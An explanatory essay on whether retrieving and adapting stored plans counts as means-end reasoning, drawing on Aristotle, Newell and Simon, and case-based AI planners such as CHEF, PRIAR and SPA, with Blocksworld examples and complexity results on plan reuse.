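# Whether retrieving and adapting stored plans is a form of means-end reasoning

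## What is means-end reasoning, and why might recalling a plan fail to count as it?

Means-end reasoning is choosing an action because one believes it will achieve, or help achieve, one's goal. Someone who opens a window to cool a room reasons this way, as does an engineer who works backwards from a finished bridge to the order of construction. Philosophers study it as part of practical reason, psychologists as problem solving, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) as planning. But people and programs often reach a goal by recalling a plan that worked before and altering it to fit, and it is disputed whether this is a form of means-end reasoning or a substitute for it.

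Suppose a traveller flies for work every month and always follows the same routine. She walks to the station, takes the 7:15 train, checks in her small case before the desk closes at 8:30, goes through security and boards. One morning the railway cancels the train. She could respond in four ways.

- She repeats the old plan by rote. She walks to the station and waits on the platform for a train that will not come.
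- She swaps in a bus. It leaves from outside the station and takes about as long as the train, so the rest of the morning goes as usual.
- She takes a slower bus, which gets in at 8:40, ten minutes after the desk closes. So she changes a later step too: she checks in on her phone and carries the case through security.
- She builds a new route from nothing. She sets the old plan aside, considers where she is, where she has to be and by when, looks at what runs at that hour, and ends up with a tram to the river and a taxi from there.

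Building the new route is the clearest case of means-end reasoning, while waiting on the platform looks like habit. The two cases involving buses are harder to classify because the traveller recalls most of her plan from memory and works out only part of it by thinking about this particular morning.

As philosophers use the word, a means need not cause its end directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means whatever may help to bring an end about, including fulfilling a precondition for it, making up part of it, or preventing something that would prevent it. Walking to the station is therefore a means to reaching the airport, even if the station lies in the wrong direction. A means may also have only some chance of working. Philosophers commonly take reasoning to be an inferential process that starts from some attitudes, such as beliefs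 and intentions, and ends by forming or changing others. In *Practical Reason* (2024), Wallace and Kiesewetter report a disagreement over whether practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, an intention to do it, or the action itself. The phrase "settling on an action" in the definition is loose enough to fit all three.

### Aristotle's syllogism, Newell and Simon's method, and AI planning

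At least three things go by the name of means-end reasoning, and a system can do one of them without the others.

The oldest account of means-end reasoning is the practical syllogism, which Aristotle uses in *De Motu Animalium*, Chapter 7, to model how thought leads to movement. A syllogism is an argument in which two premises yield a conclusion. In a practical syllogism, one premise is about something good or wanted, the other is about something possible, and the conclusion is an action. For example, I need a covering and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. Aristotle adds that people don't pause to consider an obvious premise. A man who thinks that walking is good for men does not dwell on the fact that he is a man. In the simplest case, someone wants to drink, sees something to drink, and drinks at once.

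Klaus Corcilius, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), argues that Aristotle used this comparison to explain what triggers the movement of any animal, insects included. He notes that other readings exist, and the later tradition mostly took the comparison as a picture of deliberation. On Corcilius's reading, human deliberation ends in the same trigger but reaches it by a more demanding process, which is where the means-end reasoning takes place. Aristotle describes deliberation itself in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The doctor assumes that end and asks how to reach it, then how to obtain the means, until he arrives at something he can do, which becomes his first action.

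Means-ends analysis is a search method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built into the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, and also proposed as an account of how people solve problems. Anderson (1993) describes the cycle in *Problem Solving and Learning*. The solver finds the biggest difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an action that reduces it. If the conditions for that action do not hold, bringing them about becomes a subgoal, and the cycle starts again on the subgoal. Newell and Simon give the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is the distance to the school, which he can reduce by driving. His car will not run without a new battery, so getting one becomes a subgoal. A repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone to tell the shop he needs one.

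In a trace printed in *General Problem Solver*, a short online guide, the program itself tries to turn one logical formula into another. Near the end it has "(P or Q) and R" and its target is "(Q or P) and R". It compares the two, locates the difference in the left-hand part, applies a rule that reverses the order there, and finds the result identical to the target.

In AI, planning means producing a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. A planning problem consists of the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it can be performed) and effects (what it makes true or false). *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) represents a state s as a set of facts, and an action a by its set of preconditions pre(a), a list add(a) of facts it makes true and a list del(a) of facts it makes false. The action can be performed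 in s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that s contains every precondition. Performing the action adds the facts in add(a) to s and removes those in del(a). Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, use a slightly richer version of this scheme to define a solution. A plan solves the problem if carrying out its steps in order, from the starting state, ends in a state that meets the goal. If any step's preconditions fail, the state after it is undefined and the plan is not a solution.

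Researchers most often test this in Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a gripper has to rearrange lettered blocks on a table, some stacked on others. The gripper can pick up a block from the table, put down a block it is holding, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from the one below. Under the rules in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), the gripper moves one block at a time and can grasp a block only if nothing rests on it, and no block can have more than one other directly on top.

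Suppose C sits on B, B and A are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on C and C on B. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) gives a two-step plan for this problem: pick up A, then stack A on C. Picking up A requires A to be on the table with nothing on it and the gripper to be empty, all of which is true at the start. Stacking A on C requires C to have nothing on it, which is already true, and the gripper to be holding A, which the first step makes true. Afterwards A is on C, and C is still on B.

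Under these definitions, a system can do one of the three without doing the others. The thirsty animal that sees water and drinks completes a practical syllogism in Aristotle's sense, with no search and no subgoals. The General Problem Solver performed means-ends analysis on logical formulas and took no action in the world. A planner can find the two-step plan for the tower by blind search, trying sequences of permitted moves until one reaches the goal, without ever comparing the present state with the goal to see what is missing. So evidence that a system does one of these things is not evidence that it does another, and someone who denies that a system "reasons from ends to means" ought to state which one it lacks. For the traveller, the broad sense in the definition matters most, which is whether she settles on the bus because she believes it will get her to the airport.

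### The disputed argument

A stored plan is a remembered sequence of actions that achieved some earlier goal, with or without a record of why each step is there. Retrieval is picking out a stored plan that seems to suit the present goal and situation. Critics of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have argued that the models do something like retrieval when they appear to plan. The general form of the argument applies to any system, a person included:

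1. A system that gets a plan by retrieval does not infer that plan from the end.
2. This system gets its plans by retrieval.
3. So this system does not reason from ends to means.

The conclusion that a system does not do means-end reasoning because it retrieves its plans requires two premises. The first is that means-end reasoning requires inferring the plan from the end. The second is that the system retrieves all the plans in question, not just some of them. The second is a factual claim about a particular system, and experiments can help test it. The dispute is mainly about the first. If that premise is false, even conclusive evidence that a system retrieves its plans would not settle whether it reasons from ends to means.

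The traveller on the platform makes the first premise attractive. She goes there as usual even though her train to the airport has been cancelled. If she knows about the cancellation, she cannot be guided by a belief that the train will take her to the airport. One could argue that no such belief guided her on earlier trips either, when the habit happened to work. Aristotle offers some support for this. He holds that people do not deliberate where they have no doubt, as when writing the letters of the alphabet, and that they deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because navigation is less exactly worked out. By that standard, a monthly trip on a reliable train would call for little or no deliberation.

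The definition itself, however, gives a reason to count recalling a plan as means-end reasoning. It requires that the traveller settle on the train *because* she believes it will get her there, however the train came to mind. On a normal morning she may well meet that condition without working anything out. She believes the train goes to the airport, she wants to be at the airport, and she would drop the plan at once if she heard that the line had closed, which is good evidence that the belief was supporting the choice. Newell took a similar view of problem solving in general. As Anderson reports it, Newell thought that routine and "real" problem solving differ in the amount of search. Familiarity teaches people which actions apply, so they no longer have to look for them, and they search again when something unfamiliar turns up. If he was right, there is no point at which reasoning stops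 and mere recall begins. A defender of the first premise can reply that reducing search is different from eliminating it, and that remembering a conclusion reached years ago is not making an inference today. Who is right depends partly on what makes a mental step an inference, on which philosophers have several competing theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a kind of incoherence in which someone intends an end, believes she will reach it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. A traveller who recalled the train and one who worked out this morning that the train was best can have exactly the same intentions and beliefs, and so be equally coherent. Checking for coherence therefore won't show whether the one who recalled the train engaged in means-end reasoning, because the two differ only in how they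 formed those intentions and beliefs.

### Choosing, changing and checking

Getting a plan by retrieval usually involves several steps, though the argument so far has treated it as one. Nebel and Koehler, who call the approach "planning from second principles", divide it into finding a suitable candidate in a library of old plans and then modifying the candidate so that it solves the new problem. This also requires a third step, checking whether the modified plan does solve the problem. The first premise may be true of one of these steps and false of another.

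The tower of blocks shows all three. Suppose a program has stored the plan "pick up A, stack A on C" and now faces the same problem, except that block D is on top of A. The goal is the same, so the program recalls the old plan. Its first step fails because A no longer has a clear top. Adding two steps at the start, "unstack D from A, put D on the table", repairs the plan. Going through the longer plan step by step confirms that it works.

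The first premise looks strongest when applied to how the program chooses a plan. If it picks an old plan because the old and new problem descriptions are similar, it uses the goal only to locate the plan, without checking whether the plan would achieve that goal. The same is true of a traveller for whom the word "airport" simply brings the 7:15 train to mind. But retrieval does not have to rely on resemblance. Nebel and Koehler point out that a planner could tentatively modify every plan in its library and keep the one that adapts best. Such a planner would work out what it would take for each old plan to reach the new goal, so its choice would already involve much of what the premise says is missing.

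Changing a plan looks more like means-end reasoning, at least in some cases. The repair to the tower came from asking what the failed step needed and which action would supply it, which is the subgoal step of means-ends analysis on a small scale. The traveller on the slow bus does something similar when she sees that the bus will be too late for the desk and finds another way to get her case on board. *Issues in Adaptive Planning* (Alterman, 1986), an early AI paper on reusing plans, describes a similar example. Its planner usually changes flights by leaving through the arrival gate, finding out the departure gate, walking there and boarding. That works in a small airport, but at Kennedy Airport in New York the two gates may be in different terminals, and walking between them may not be practical. Still, not every change involves thinking about the end. A traveller might replace "train" with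 "bus" merely because both are public transport, without considering when the bus arrives. If the bus is the fast one, she arrives in time, and an observer could not tell whether she had looked up the timetable.

Checking a plan runs in the other direction, from the actions to their results, and for Blocksworld a program can do it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) generated 9,132 Blocksworld problems with solutions of 3 to 39 actions and judged candidate plans with VAL, a validator that simulates a plan, tests the preconditions of its actions and then tests whether the goal holds at the end. The result doesn't depend on where the plan came from, so a plan that someone worked out, a plan copied from a library and a lucky guess all pass if they reach the goal.

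A check of this kind does not produce a plan, but it bears directly on the "because" in the definition. Suppose the traveller remembers the bus, works through the morning in her head, sees that the bus gets her to the gate in time, and takes it for that reason. She has then chosen the bus because she believes it will achieve her end, even though the idea came from memory. The case is different if something else does the checking. VAL has no end of its own and does not choose a plan. When one program only proposes plans and a separate validator rejects the bad ones, the two together may reliably reach the goal even though the program that recalls the plans never checks whether they would work.

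## How does a case-based planner find an old plan and change it?

Case-based planning is the branch of AI planning that solves new problems by retrieving and adapting stored plans. One of its earliest programs, Hammond's CHEF, creates Szechwan recipes by altering ones it already has. *Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986) treats planning as mostly a matter of remembering. Hammond points out that a surgeon plans an operation by recalling similar ones and adjusting what worked, rather than building it from elementary steps. CHEF puts a recipe together before testing it, like a program that proposes plans for a validator to check. But when the test fails, CHEF uses the result to change both the recipe and its own memory.

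### A recipe for beef and broccoli

The user gives CHEF a list of goals, and the program looks for a single recipe that meets as many of them as possible. In Hammond's main example, the goals are to make a stir-fried dish, include beef and include broccoli. The closest recipe in memory, beef with green beans, meets the first two goals exactly and the third in part, since green beans and broccoli are both vegetables.

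The goals that matter most in choosing an old plan are the ones that would be hardest to add to it later. Hammond imagines a planner that has to design a five-storey building of steel and glass and has two designs on file, a two-storey one in steel and glass and a five-storey one in brick. The steel and glass design is the better start, because adding storeys is easier than changing the material throughout.

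CHEF then replaces the green beans with broccoli, using two kinds of stored knowledge. Modification rules describe how to add a type of ingredient to a type of dish, such as fruit to a soufflé. Critics, each tied to a particular ingredient, adjust the details. The broccoli critic adds a step to chop the broccoli into chunks before frying. The resulting recipe is to fry the beef with its seasonings for one minute, then add the broccoli and fry everything for three more minutes.

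CHEF also lists the qualities the dish should have, such as tender beef, crisp broccoli and a savoury taste. Instead of cooking the dish, it runs a simulator that applies rules about what each cooking step does to each ingredient. CHEF compares the result with its list and finds that the broccoli is soggy.

To find the reason, CHEF chains backwards through the same rules, filling in answers to a fixed set of questions. The three-minute frying step should have made the broccoli crisp, but during that step the beef released 4.8 teaspoons of thin liquid into the pan, which spoiled it. The liquid is a side effect that serves no goal. But the frying also meets the goals of making the beef tender and the dish savoury, so deleting the step would lose something the user wants.

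CHEF matches this explanation against about twenty stored patterns of failure, each with general remedies. In the matching pattern, a side effect of one action spoils a condition for another action happening at the same time. The remedies are to split the step in two, to do the first action in a way that avoids the side effect, or to add something that cancels the side effect. CHEF finds a workable version of only the first remedy. The new recipe fries the broccoli alone for three minutes and takes it out, fries the beef and seasonings for three minutes, and then returns the broccoli for a final half minute.

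### Remembering the failure

CHEF stores the repaired recipe unchanged, with every time and quantity, but files it under labels more general than its ingredients. Some labels are goals the recipe meets, such as a stir-fried dish, beef, broccoli and, more generally, meat and a vegetable. Another is the failure it avoids.

That label is useful only if CHEF can predict when the failure will happen again, so the program traces its explanation back to the requested features that caused the failure. Because the rule that explains the liquid applies to any meat, the warning covers frying any meat together with any vegetable that should stay crisp. CHEF also derives a second warning from the same rules, about frying crisp vegetables with liquid seasonings, although no dish has yet failed that way.

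A later request is for a stir-fry of chicken and snow peas. The warning about meat applies, so CHEF adds avoiding this kind of sogginess to the user's three goals. According to Hammond, its memory also contains a recipe for chicken and green beans, which is closer to the request than beef and broccoli is, and CHEF would have used it if the beef and broccoli had not gone wrong. But CHEF starts from the beef recipe, because that is the one it has filed as avoiding the failure. It replaces the beef with chicken and the broccoli with snow peas, and adds a step for boning the chicken. The peas go into the pan first and come out before the meat goes in, as the broccoli did.

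CHEF uses goals at nearly every point in this process, to choose a recipe, to decide which ingredients to swap, and to judge the result. It uses causal knowledge more narrowly, to simulate a dish and to explain a failure. For the chicken and snow peas, it matched "meat", "crisp vegetable" and "stir-fry" against stored tests and added a goal that led it to a recipe, without constructing a causal explanation. It had those tests only because it had earlier worked out, from a beef dish, how meat spoils vegetables, and it did not have to repeat that inference.

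In the runs Hammond reports, CHEF started with ten recipes and created twenty-one more. A few of these recipes show a weakness in storing a recipe as a bare list of ingredients and steps. A strawberry soufflé fell because the fruit added too much liquid, and CHEF repaired it with extra egg white. Hammond then asked for a chocolate soufflé when the strawberry soufflé was the only one in memory. CHEF replaced the fruit with chocolate without taking into account that the extra egg white was there to balance the liquid from the strawberries. It kept the egg white, and the soufflé came out dry.

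CHEF did better with duck dumplings. They had come out greasy, so it added a step to remove the fat from the duck and attached that step to duck as a critic. When it later adapted the recipe to make chicken dumplings, it dropped the step along with the duck, because the step was tied to the ingredient that made it necessary. The egg white, by contrast, had become just another part of the recipe.

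### Plans that record what each step is for

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, describe PRIAR, a planner that stores such reasons with every plan. The basic unit is a causal link, a record that one step makes true a condition that a later step or the goal needs. They call it a validation and write it as ⟨E, n<sub>s</sub>, C, n<sub>d</sub>⟩, meaning that effect E of step n<sub>s</sub> satisfies condition C of step n<sub>d</sub>. PRIAR treats the starting state as a first step whose effects are the facts initially true, and the goal as a last step whose conditions are the things wanted.

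Together, a plan's validations explain why it works. In the two-step tower plan "pick up A, stack A on C", one validation links the starting state to the first step (A has a clear top), one links the first step to the second (A is in the gripper), and one links the second step to the goal (A is on C).

In a new situation that explanation can break in several ways. A new goal may have no validation supporting it. A validation may fail, as when block D turns out to be on A. A validation may also become unnecessary because the goal it led to is no longer wanted. PRIAR adapts a plan by finding and repairing these breaks.

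Kambhampati and Hendler give a trace in which most of an old plan needs attention. The old plan stacks six separate blocks, with A on B, B on C, C on D, D on E and E on F. The new problem calls for a tower of five objects, with L on P, P on O, O on M and M on N. At the start, M is already on N, O is on P, and L is a pyramid, not a block.

PRIAR works in three stages. In the mapping and interpretation stage, it pairs each old object with a new one (A with L, B with P, C with O, D with M and E with N) and marks the facts and goals that differ.

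Annotation verification then goes through the validations:

- The new problem does not ask for anything to go on F, so PRIAR deletes that part of the plan.
- M is on N from the start, so PRIAR deletes the steps that would have put it there.
- The old method of getting A onto B works only for blocks. PRIAR removes it and leaves an open task, to get the pyramid L onto P in some other way.
- The old plan assumed that O would be on the table, so moving O onto M also becomes an open task.
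- The old plan assumed that P would have a clear top, but O is on it, so clearing P is another open task.

Of the five old stacking actions, only the one that puts P on O survives as it was.

The last stage, refitting, passes this half-finished plan to an ordinary planner, a version of the existing program NONLIN. The planner works out how to carry out the open tasks, favouring choices that disturb the rest of the plan least. An open task is an end that still lacks a means, so refitting amounts to planning from scratch on a smaller problem.

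The validations also help PRIAR choose which old plan to use. It estimates how many breaks each candidate would have in the new situation, and of what kinds, and prefers the one that seems to need the least repair. It can therefore pass over a plan for a problem that looks similar and choose one that needs less work.

Kambhampati and Hendler compared this with planning from scratch in about eighty sets of trials on block-stacking problems. Reuse cut planning time by 30% to 98%, and by 79% on average. The savings grew with the size of the problem. A four-block problem took 4.0 seconds from scratch and 2.4 seconds when PRIAR adapted a three-block plan. A twelve-block problem took 1,758.6 seconds from scratch, 77.1 seconds from the same three-block plan, and 21.2 seconds from a ten-block plan.

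These figures measure the time taken to adapt a plan that the experimenters supplied, so they exclude the time needed to search a large library for one. PRIAR was also compared with a slow planner. When that planner reached a dead end, it undid its most recent choice first, whether or not that choice had caused the problem, and Kambhampati and Hendler themselves call this method very inefficient. Reuse would have saved less time against a faster planner. They add that reuse can do no better than planning from scratch when the old plan is unsuitable, and that the adapted plan, though still correct, may be worse than a new one.

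They object that CHEF's modification rules ignore the causal structure inside a plan, so CHEF can produce recipes that are wrong even by the standard of its own knowledge. The broccoli recipe supports this objection. CHEF already contained the rules that meat sweats when stir-fried and that too much liquid makes vegetables soggy, since it used both to explain the failure, but it did not apply them when it replaced the green beans with broccoli.

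Hammond compares CHEF with programs that explain every new plan. Explanation takes a lot of work, Hammond argues, and a planner that makes small changes to recipes known to work can wait until one fails before explaining it. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. A soggy dish in a simulator does none, but Kambhampati and Hendler have in mind fields where a failed plan does real damage or where no simulator is available.

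PRIAR's guarantee is also limited, because it ensures only that a plan is correct according to the planner's descriptions of its actions, which may be incomplete. If those descriptions left out the fact that meat sweats, PRIAR would plan to fry the beef and broccoli together and find no broken validation. Kambhampati and Hendler accept this and suggest combining PRIAR with the kind of simulation and repair that CHEF does.

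### Replaying decisions instead of changing steps

CHEF and PRIAR start from a finished plan and alter it. Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in the 1980s that a program could instead store the decisions that led to the plan and replay them. He called this derivational analogy, and his colleague Manuela Veloso built it into a planner named Prodigy/Analogy. The stored record includes which goal the planner worked on at each point, which action it chose and why.

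Given a new problem, the program starts planning from the new goal and checks the record at each choice. If the old reason still holds, it makes the same choice without searching. Otherwise, it plans that part from scratch and returns to the record when it can.

Suppose the air traveller whose train is cancelled remembers the decision "take the quickest thing from near home that arrives before the desk closes at 8:30" rather than the 7:15 train itself. When she applies it that morning, the train isn't running and the slow bus arrives at 8:40, so she takes the fast bus. Her plan for the day contained no vehicle until she made this choice, so she never replaced one vehicle with another in an old plan.

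A program that alters an old plan keeps every step unless it has a reason to remove one, which is how the extra egg white got into the chocolate soufflé. In a replay, the program includes a step only if it chooses that step again. The extra egg white was needed because of the liquid in the strawberries, and a chocolate soufflé has no strawberries, so the program would have no reason to add it.

The disadvantage of replaying decisions is that someone or something must have recorded them. CHEF could begin with ten recipes of unknown origin, but a program that replays decisions cannot use a cookbook recipe until someone supplies the reasoning behind it. PRIAR falls in between. Its validations normally come from the planner that made the plan, but Kambhampati and Hendler note that a program can also work them out afterwards from the plan and the descriptions of the actions. With simple action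 descriptions this takes polynomial time, so the time needed grows fairly slowly with the size of the plan. However, validations record what each step contributes, not which alternatives the planner rejected.

### What do the old plans add?

If a program can recover the reasons for a plan from its descriptions of the actions, the plan can't give it much new information. In PRIAR, the library only makes planning faster. PRIAR can abandon an old plan at any point and search the full range of plans it would have searched from scratch, so the underlying planner could in principle have solved all the same problems without the library.

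CHEF depends on its library far more. It can make a dish only by altering another dish, and its recipes contain much of its information about how to put a dish together.

PLEXUS, the adaptive planner that Alterman illustrated with a change of flights at Kennedy Airport, also relies on its library. *Adaptive Planning*, another paper on the program, says that it exploits the fact that many everyday planning situations are habitual, and refits an old plan by interpreting its current situation. According to Kambhampati and Hendler, PLEXUS mostly discovers that a plan does not fit by trying to carry it out. It then uses cues from the situation, and the plan's place among related plans in the library, to find a replacement for the part that failed, and continues. The library's organisation thus supplies some of the knowledge that PRIAR would get from its descriptions of actions.

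Zhuo, Kambhampati and Nguyen (2012) argue in *Model-Lite Case-Based Planning* that case-based planning was originally meant, in part, to supply missing knowledge. In many fields nobody can fully describe what each action requires and does, but people have records of plans that worked. Most later research, including Kambhampati's own work on PRIAR, assumed complete descriptions and used old plans to save time. The 2012 paper returns to the earlier purpose with a program called ML-CBP, which takes as input a library of successful plans and a set of action descriptions with some preconditions or effects missing.

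In the paper's worked example, block C sits on A, while A, B and D are on the table. The goal is a tower with D on C, C on B and B on A. ML-CBP first takes each part of the goal separately and plans for it with the incomplete descriptions. From these rough plans it keeps pairs of actions in which one supplies a condition for the other:

- pick up B, stack B on A
- unstack C from A, stack C on B
- pick up D, stack D on C

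The pairs do not specify the order in which to build the tower, or that C has to go somewhere else while B goes onto A.

The program then turns to its library. It renames the blocks in each old plan so that the old problem resembles the new one as closely as possible. It scores each possible renaming m of an old plan p<sub>i</sub> by counting shared facts:

λ(p<sub>i</sub>, m) = |(s<sub>0</sub><sup>i</sup>|<sub>m</sub>) ∩ s<sub>0</sub>| + |(g<sup>i</sup>|<sub>m</sub>) ∩ g|

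s<sub>0</sub> and g are the starting state and goal of the new problem, and s<sub>0</sub><sup>i</sup>|<sub>m</sub> and g<sup>i</sup>|<sub>m</sub> are those of the old problem after the renaming. The best score for one old plan is 10, because its problem shares seven facts about the starting state and all three parts of the goal with the new problem. After renaming, that plan becomes "pick up B, stack B on A, pick up C, stack C on B, pick up D, stack D on C". Another old plan becomes "unstack B from C, put down B, unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on A, pick up C, stack C on B".

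ML-CBP looks for runs of actions that occur in at least a set number of old plans, on the theory that a run which has worked repeatedly is more likely to work again. With that number set to one, both plans qualify in full. They share the four actions that put B on A and C on B, so the program joins them there. It then drops any actions at the front of the joined plan that cannot be carried out. Here it drops the first two, because B is not on C in the initial state. The remaining eight steps form a correct plan, which moves C to the table and then builds the tower from the bottom up.

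The instruction to put C down and the order of building both came from the library. A planner with complete descriptions could have derived them. The old plans supplied what the rough plans left out, but only as sequences that had worked, with no record of why. ML-CBP checks that a plan can be carried out before accepting it, but the check uses the same incomplete descriptions, so a plan can pass and still fail in practice.

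### Ranking the programs

These programs differ in how much they work out what each step is for in the new problem. Prodigy/Analogy does this the most, adding a step to the new plan only when it finds that there is still a reason for it. PRIAR does almost as much. It keeps sound parts of the old plan without choosing them again, but it checks the recorded purpose of every part and plans from ends to means wherever it finds a gap.

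CHEF comes next, though its rank depends on the dish. With beef and broccoli, it traced a failure to its cause and worked out which goals the faulty step served before deciding how to change it. With chicken and snow peas, it applied the result of that work and swapped ingredients by rule, which on its own would rank CHEF near the bottom.

PLEXUS is harder to place. Like CHEF, it waits until something goes wrong, but it then looks for a replacement among related plans without first explaining what caused the failure, so it probably ranks a little lower than CHEF.

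ML-CBP uses the least means-end reasoning of these planners, although it begins with some when it looks for causal pairs, in which one action supplies a condition the other needs. Most of the finished plan comes from matching and counting. Putting C on the table is the right move because it clears the top of A for B, but that step is in none of the causal pairs. ML-CBP adopts it because it was part of a sequence that had worked before.

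## Is adapting an old plan a different computation from building a new one?

PRIAR fills the gaps in an old plan by passing them to an ordinary planner. If all adaptation works this way, changing an old plan and building a new one are the same activity with different starting points. In *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* (1995), Hanks and Weld turned this idea into a program called SPA ("systematic plan adaptor") and proved what it can and cannot do.

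### Searching through unfinished plans

SPA works on partial plans, which consist of steps, constraints on the steps' order and on the objects they involve, and causal links. The smallest partial plan, called the null plan, contains only two dummy steps, which represent the starting state and the goal, as in PRIAR.

A partial plan can have two kinds of flaw. An open condition is a precondition that no causal link supports. A threat is a step that could come between the two ends of a causal link and undo the condition the link carries. A plan with no flaws is a solution. To fix an open condition, SPA links it to a step that supplies it, either one already in the plan or a new one. To remove a threat, SPA moves the threatening step before or after the link, or restricts the objects involved so that the step cannot undo the condition.

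Each possible fix produces a slightly fuller plan, so the partial plans form a tree, with the null plan at the root and finished plans at the tips. Planning from scratch starts at the root and moves outwards one fix at a time. Adaptation starts at the stored plan, which may be on the wrong branch, so SPA must also be able to move back towards the root by undoing fixes. When it undoes a fix, it adds the plan without that fix to its list of candidates, along with every plan that repairs the same flaw in another way.

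SPA labels each constraint with the reason it was introduced: to add a step, to support a condition, or to protect a causal link from a threat. It can then undo a decision cleanly by removing everything with that decision's label. It does so only if nothing else in the plan depends on the decision, and it deletes a step once the step has lost its last causal link.

SPA uses the same operations whether it starts from a stored plan or from nothing, except that it may have to undo parts of a stored plan. Hanks and Weld conclude that planning from scratch is a special case of adaptation in which there is no old plan to exploit.

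SPA is provably sound, meaning that any plan it returns will achieve the goal, provided the actions work as described. It is also provably complete, meaning that it will eventually find a solution if one exists, whatever stored plan it begins with, although a badly chosen plan can waste a lot of time. The completeness proof relies on SPA's ability to keep undoing decisions until it gets back to the null plan. At each stage it explores all the alternatives to the decision it has just undone, so it eventually covers the whole tree.

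One exception shows why the recorded reasons matter. If a stored plan contains a step that serves no purpose, SPA would never have added that step itself, so it has no decision to undo and gets stuck before reaching the null plan. Hanks and Weld solve this by having the program delete any step that supports nothing, which would also remove an ingredient like the leftover egg white in CHEF's chocolate soufflé.

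### Adding a block to the bottom of a tower

Hanks and Weld's version of Blocksworld has no gripper. One action puts a block on another, and in the simplest description it requires both blocks to have clear tops.

Suppose A, B, C and D are all on the table, and the stored plan builds a tower with A on B and B on C:

1. Put B on C.
2. Put A on B.

The order matters because B can be moved only while its top is clear, and putting A on B first would cover it. SPA would have stored this ordering with a label recording that it keeps B's top clear.

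The new goal is a taller tower, with A on B, B on C and C on D. SPA first compares the old problem with the new one. The two old steps still achieve parts of the new goal, and the blocks they need clear are still clear at the start, so all their causal links hold. Nothing in the old plan supports "C is on D", so it becomes an open condition.

No step in the plan puts C on D, so SPA adds one. The new step needs C and D to have clear tops, and both do at the start, so SPA links those preconditions to the starting state. This creates a threat. "Put B on C" covers C, and nothing yet prevents it from happening before C is moved. SPA cannot place it before the starting state, so it places it after the new step. The finished plan is:

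1. Put C on D.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

SPA keeps both old steps and inserts the new one before them, because C must have a clear top when it is moved.

The number of decisions gives a rough measure of how much work adaptation saves. Building this plan from scratch takes eleven decisions: three to add the steps, six to support their preconditions and two to order them. Adapting the old plan takes four: one to add a step, two to support its preconditions and one to order it.

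Hanks and Weld estimate the cost of search from numbers like these. If a planner has b options at each decision and needs n decisions, it may have to examine up to about b<sup>n</sup> possibilities. Adaptation has one more option each time, undoing something, but may need only k decisions. It is likely to be faster when

(b + 1)<sup>k</sup> < b<sup>n</sup>

With three options per decision, an unguided planner would examine at most 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 possibilities to adapt the tower plan and 3<sup>11</sup> = 177,147 to build it from scratch. A good planner would examine far fewer either way. With b = 3, adaptation has the lower limit as long as it needs no more than about 79% of the decisions that planning from scratch would need. Hanks and Weld take this to mean that adaptation keeps its advantage when up to roughly 40% of the old steps are wrong, since replacing a step involves both removing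 it and adding another. They describe the analysis as a loose guide.

### Reversing the tower

Suppose there are only three blocks, A, B and C, all on the table, and the goal is the original tower upside down, with C on B and B on A. Taken literally, the stored plan achieves no part of this goal, so both its steps lose their purpose and SPA is back at the null plan.

But if A and C swap names, the stored plan becomes "put B on A, put C on B", which solves the new problem. Nebel and Koehler state the general rule that if renaming the objects makes the old starting state and goal identical to the new ones, the renamed plan solves the new problem.

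The program doesn't need to search through plans, but it still has to find the right renaming. Three blocks can be renamed in six ways and eight blocks in 40,320. SPA's general-purpose matching method tries them all. Hanks and Weld found that with such a method, solving an eight-block problem from a stored solution to the same problem took longer than adapting a plan for a smaller one. The stored solution needed no changes, but matching it to the problem took more time than skipping the adaptation saved. For later experiments they switched to a faster matching method designed for Blocksworld.

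### How hard is it to change a plan?

A more sophisticated program than SPA might make adapting an old plan easier than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler asked whether any program could guarantee that adaptation would be easier.

Their answer uses standard categories from the theory of computation. A problem counts as easy if the time to solve it grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of its size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder still. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is, in general, PSPACE-complete.

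Nebel and Koehler define the task of changing a plan this way: given an old plan, a new problem and a number k, decide whether some plan for the new problem keeps at least k of the old steps. They prove that this is PSPACE-complete too. Part of the proof is that if the old plan is empty and k is zero, the task is just to decide whether the new problem has a solution, so changing plans cannot be easier in general than making them.

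Adapting an old plan can be harder than building a new one, however, if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler describe a kind of problem that is easy to solve from scratch but NP-complete under that requirement. Their construction amounts to a puzzle with two tokens, marked "true" and "false", for each of several variables. The old plan throws all the tokens away. The new goal requires that at least one token for each variable survive and that a list of conditions be met, such as "either the 'true' token for variable 1 or the 'false' token for variable 3 must survive". These conditions can be tested only after the part of the plan that throws tokens away.

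A planner that starts from scratch discards nothing and passes every test. But a planner that may drop only one old step per variable must discard one of each pair, so it has to find a combination of "true" and "false" that satisfies every condition on the list. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The difficulty comes entirely from having to keep old steps. A version of the result holds even when the old and new problems have the same starting state and their goals differ by a single fact.

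Nebel and Koehler also show that, even without the requirement to preserve old steps, changing a plan to meet one extra goal cannot be easy when planning is hard. If it were, a planner could start with an empty plan and no goals, add the goals one at a time, and change the plan after each addition. It would reach a full solution after as many easy changes as there are goals, so planning would be easy too.

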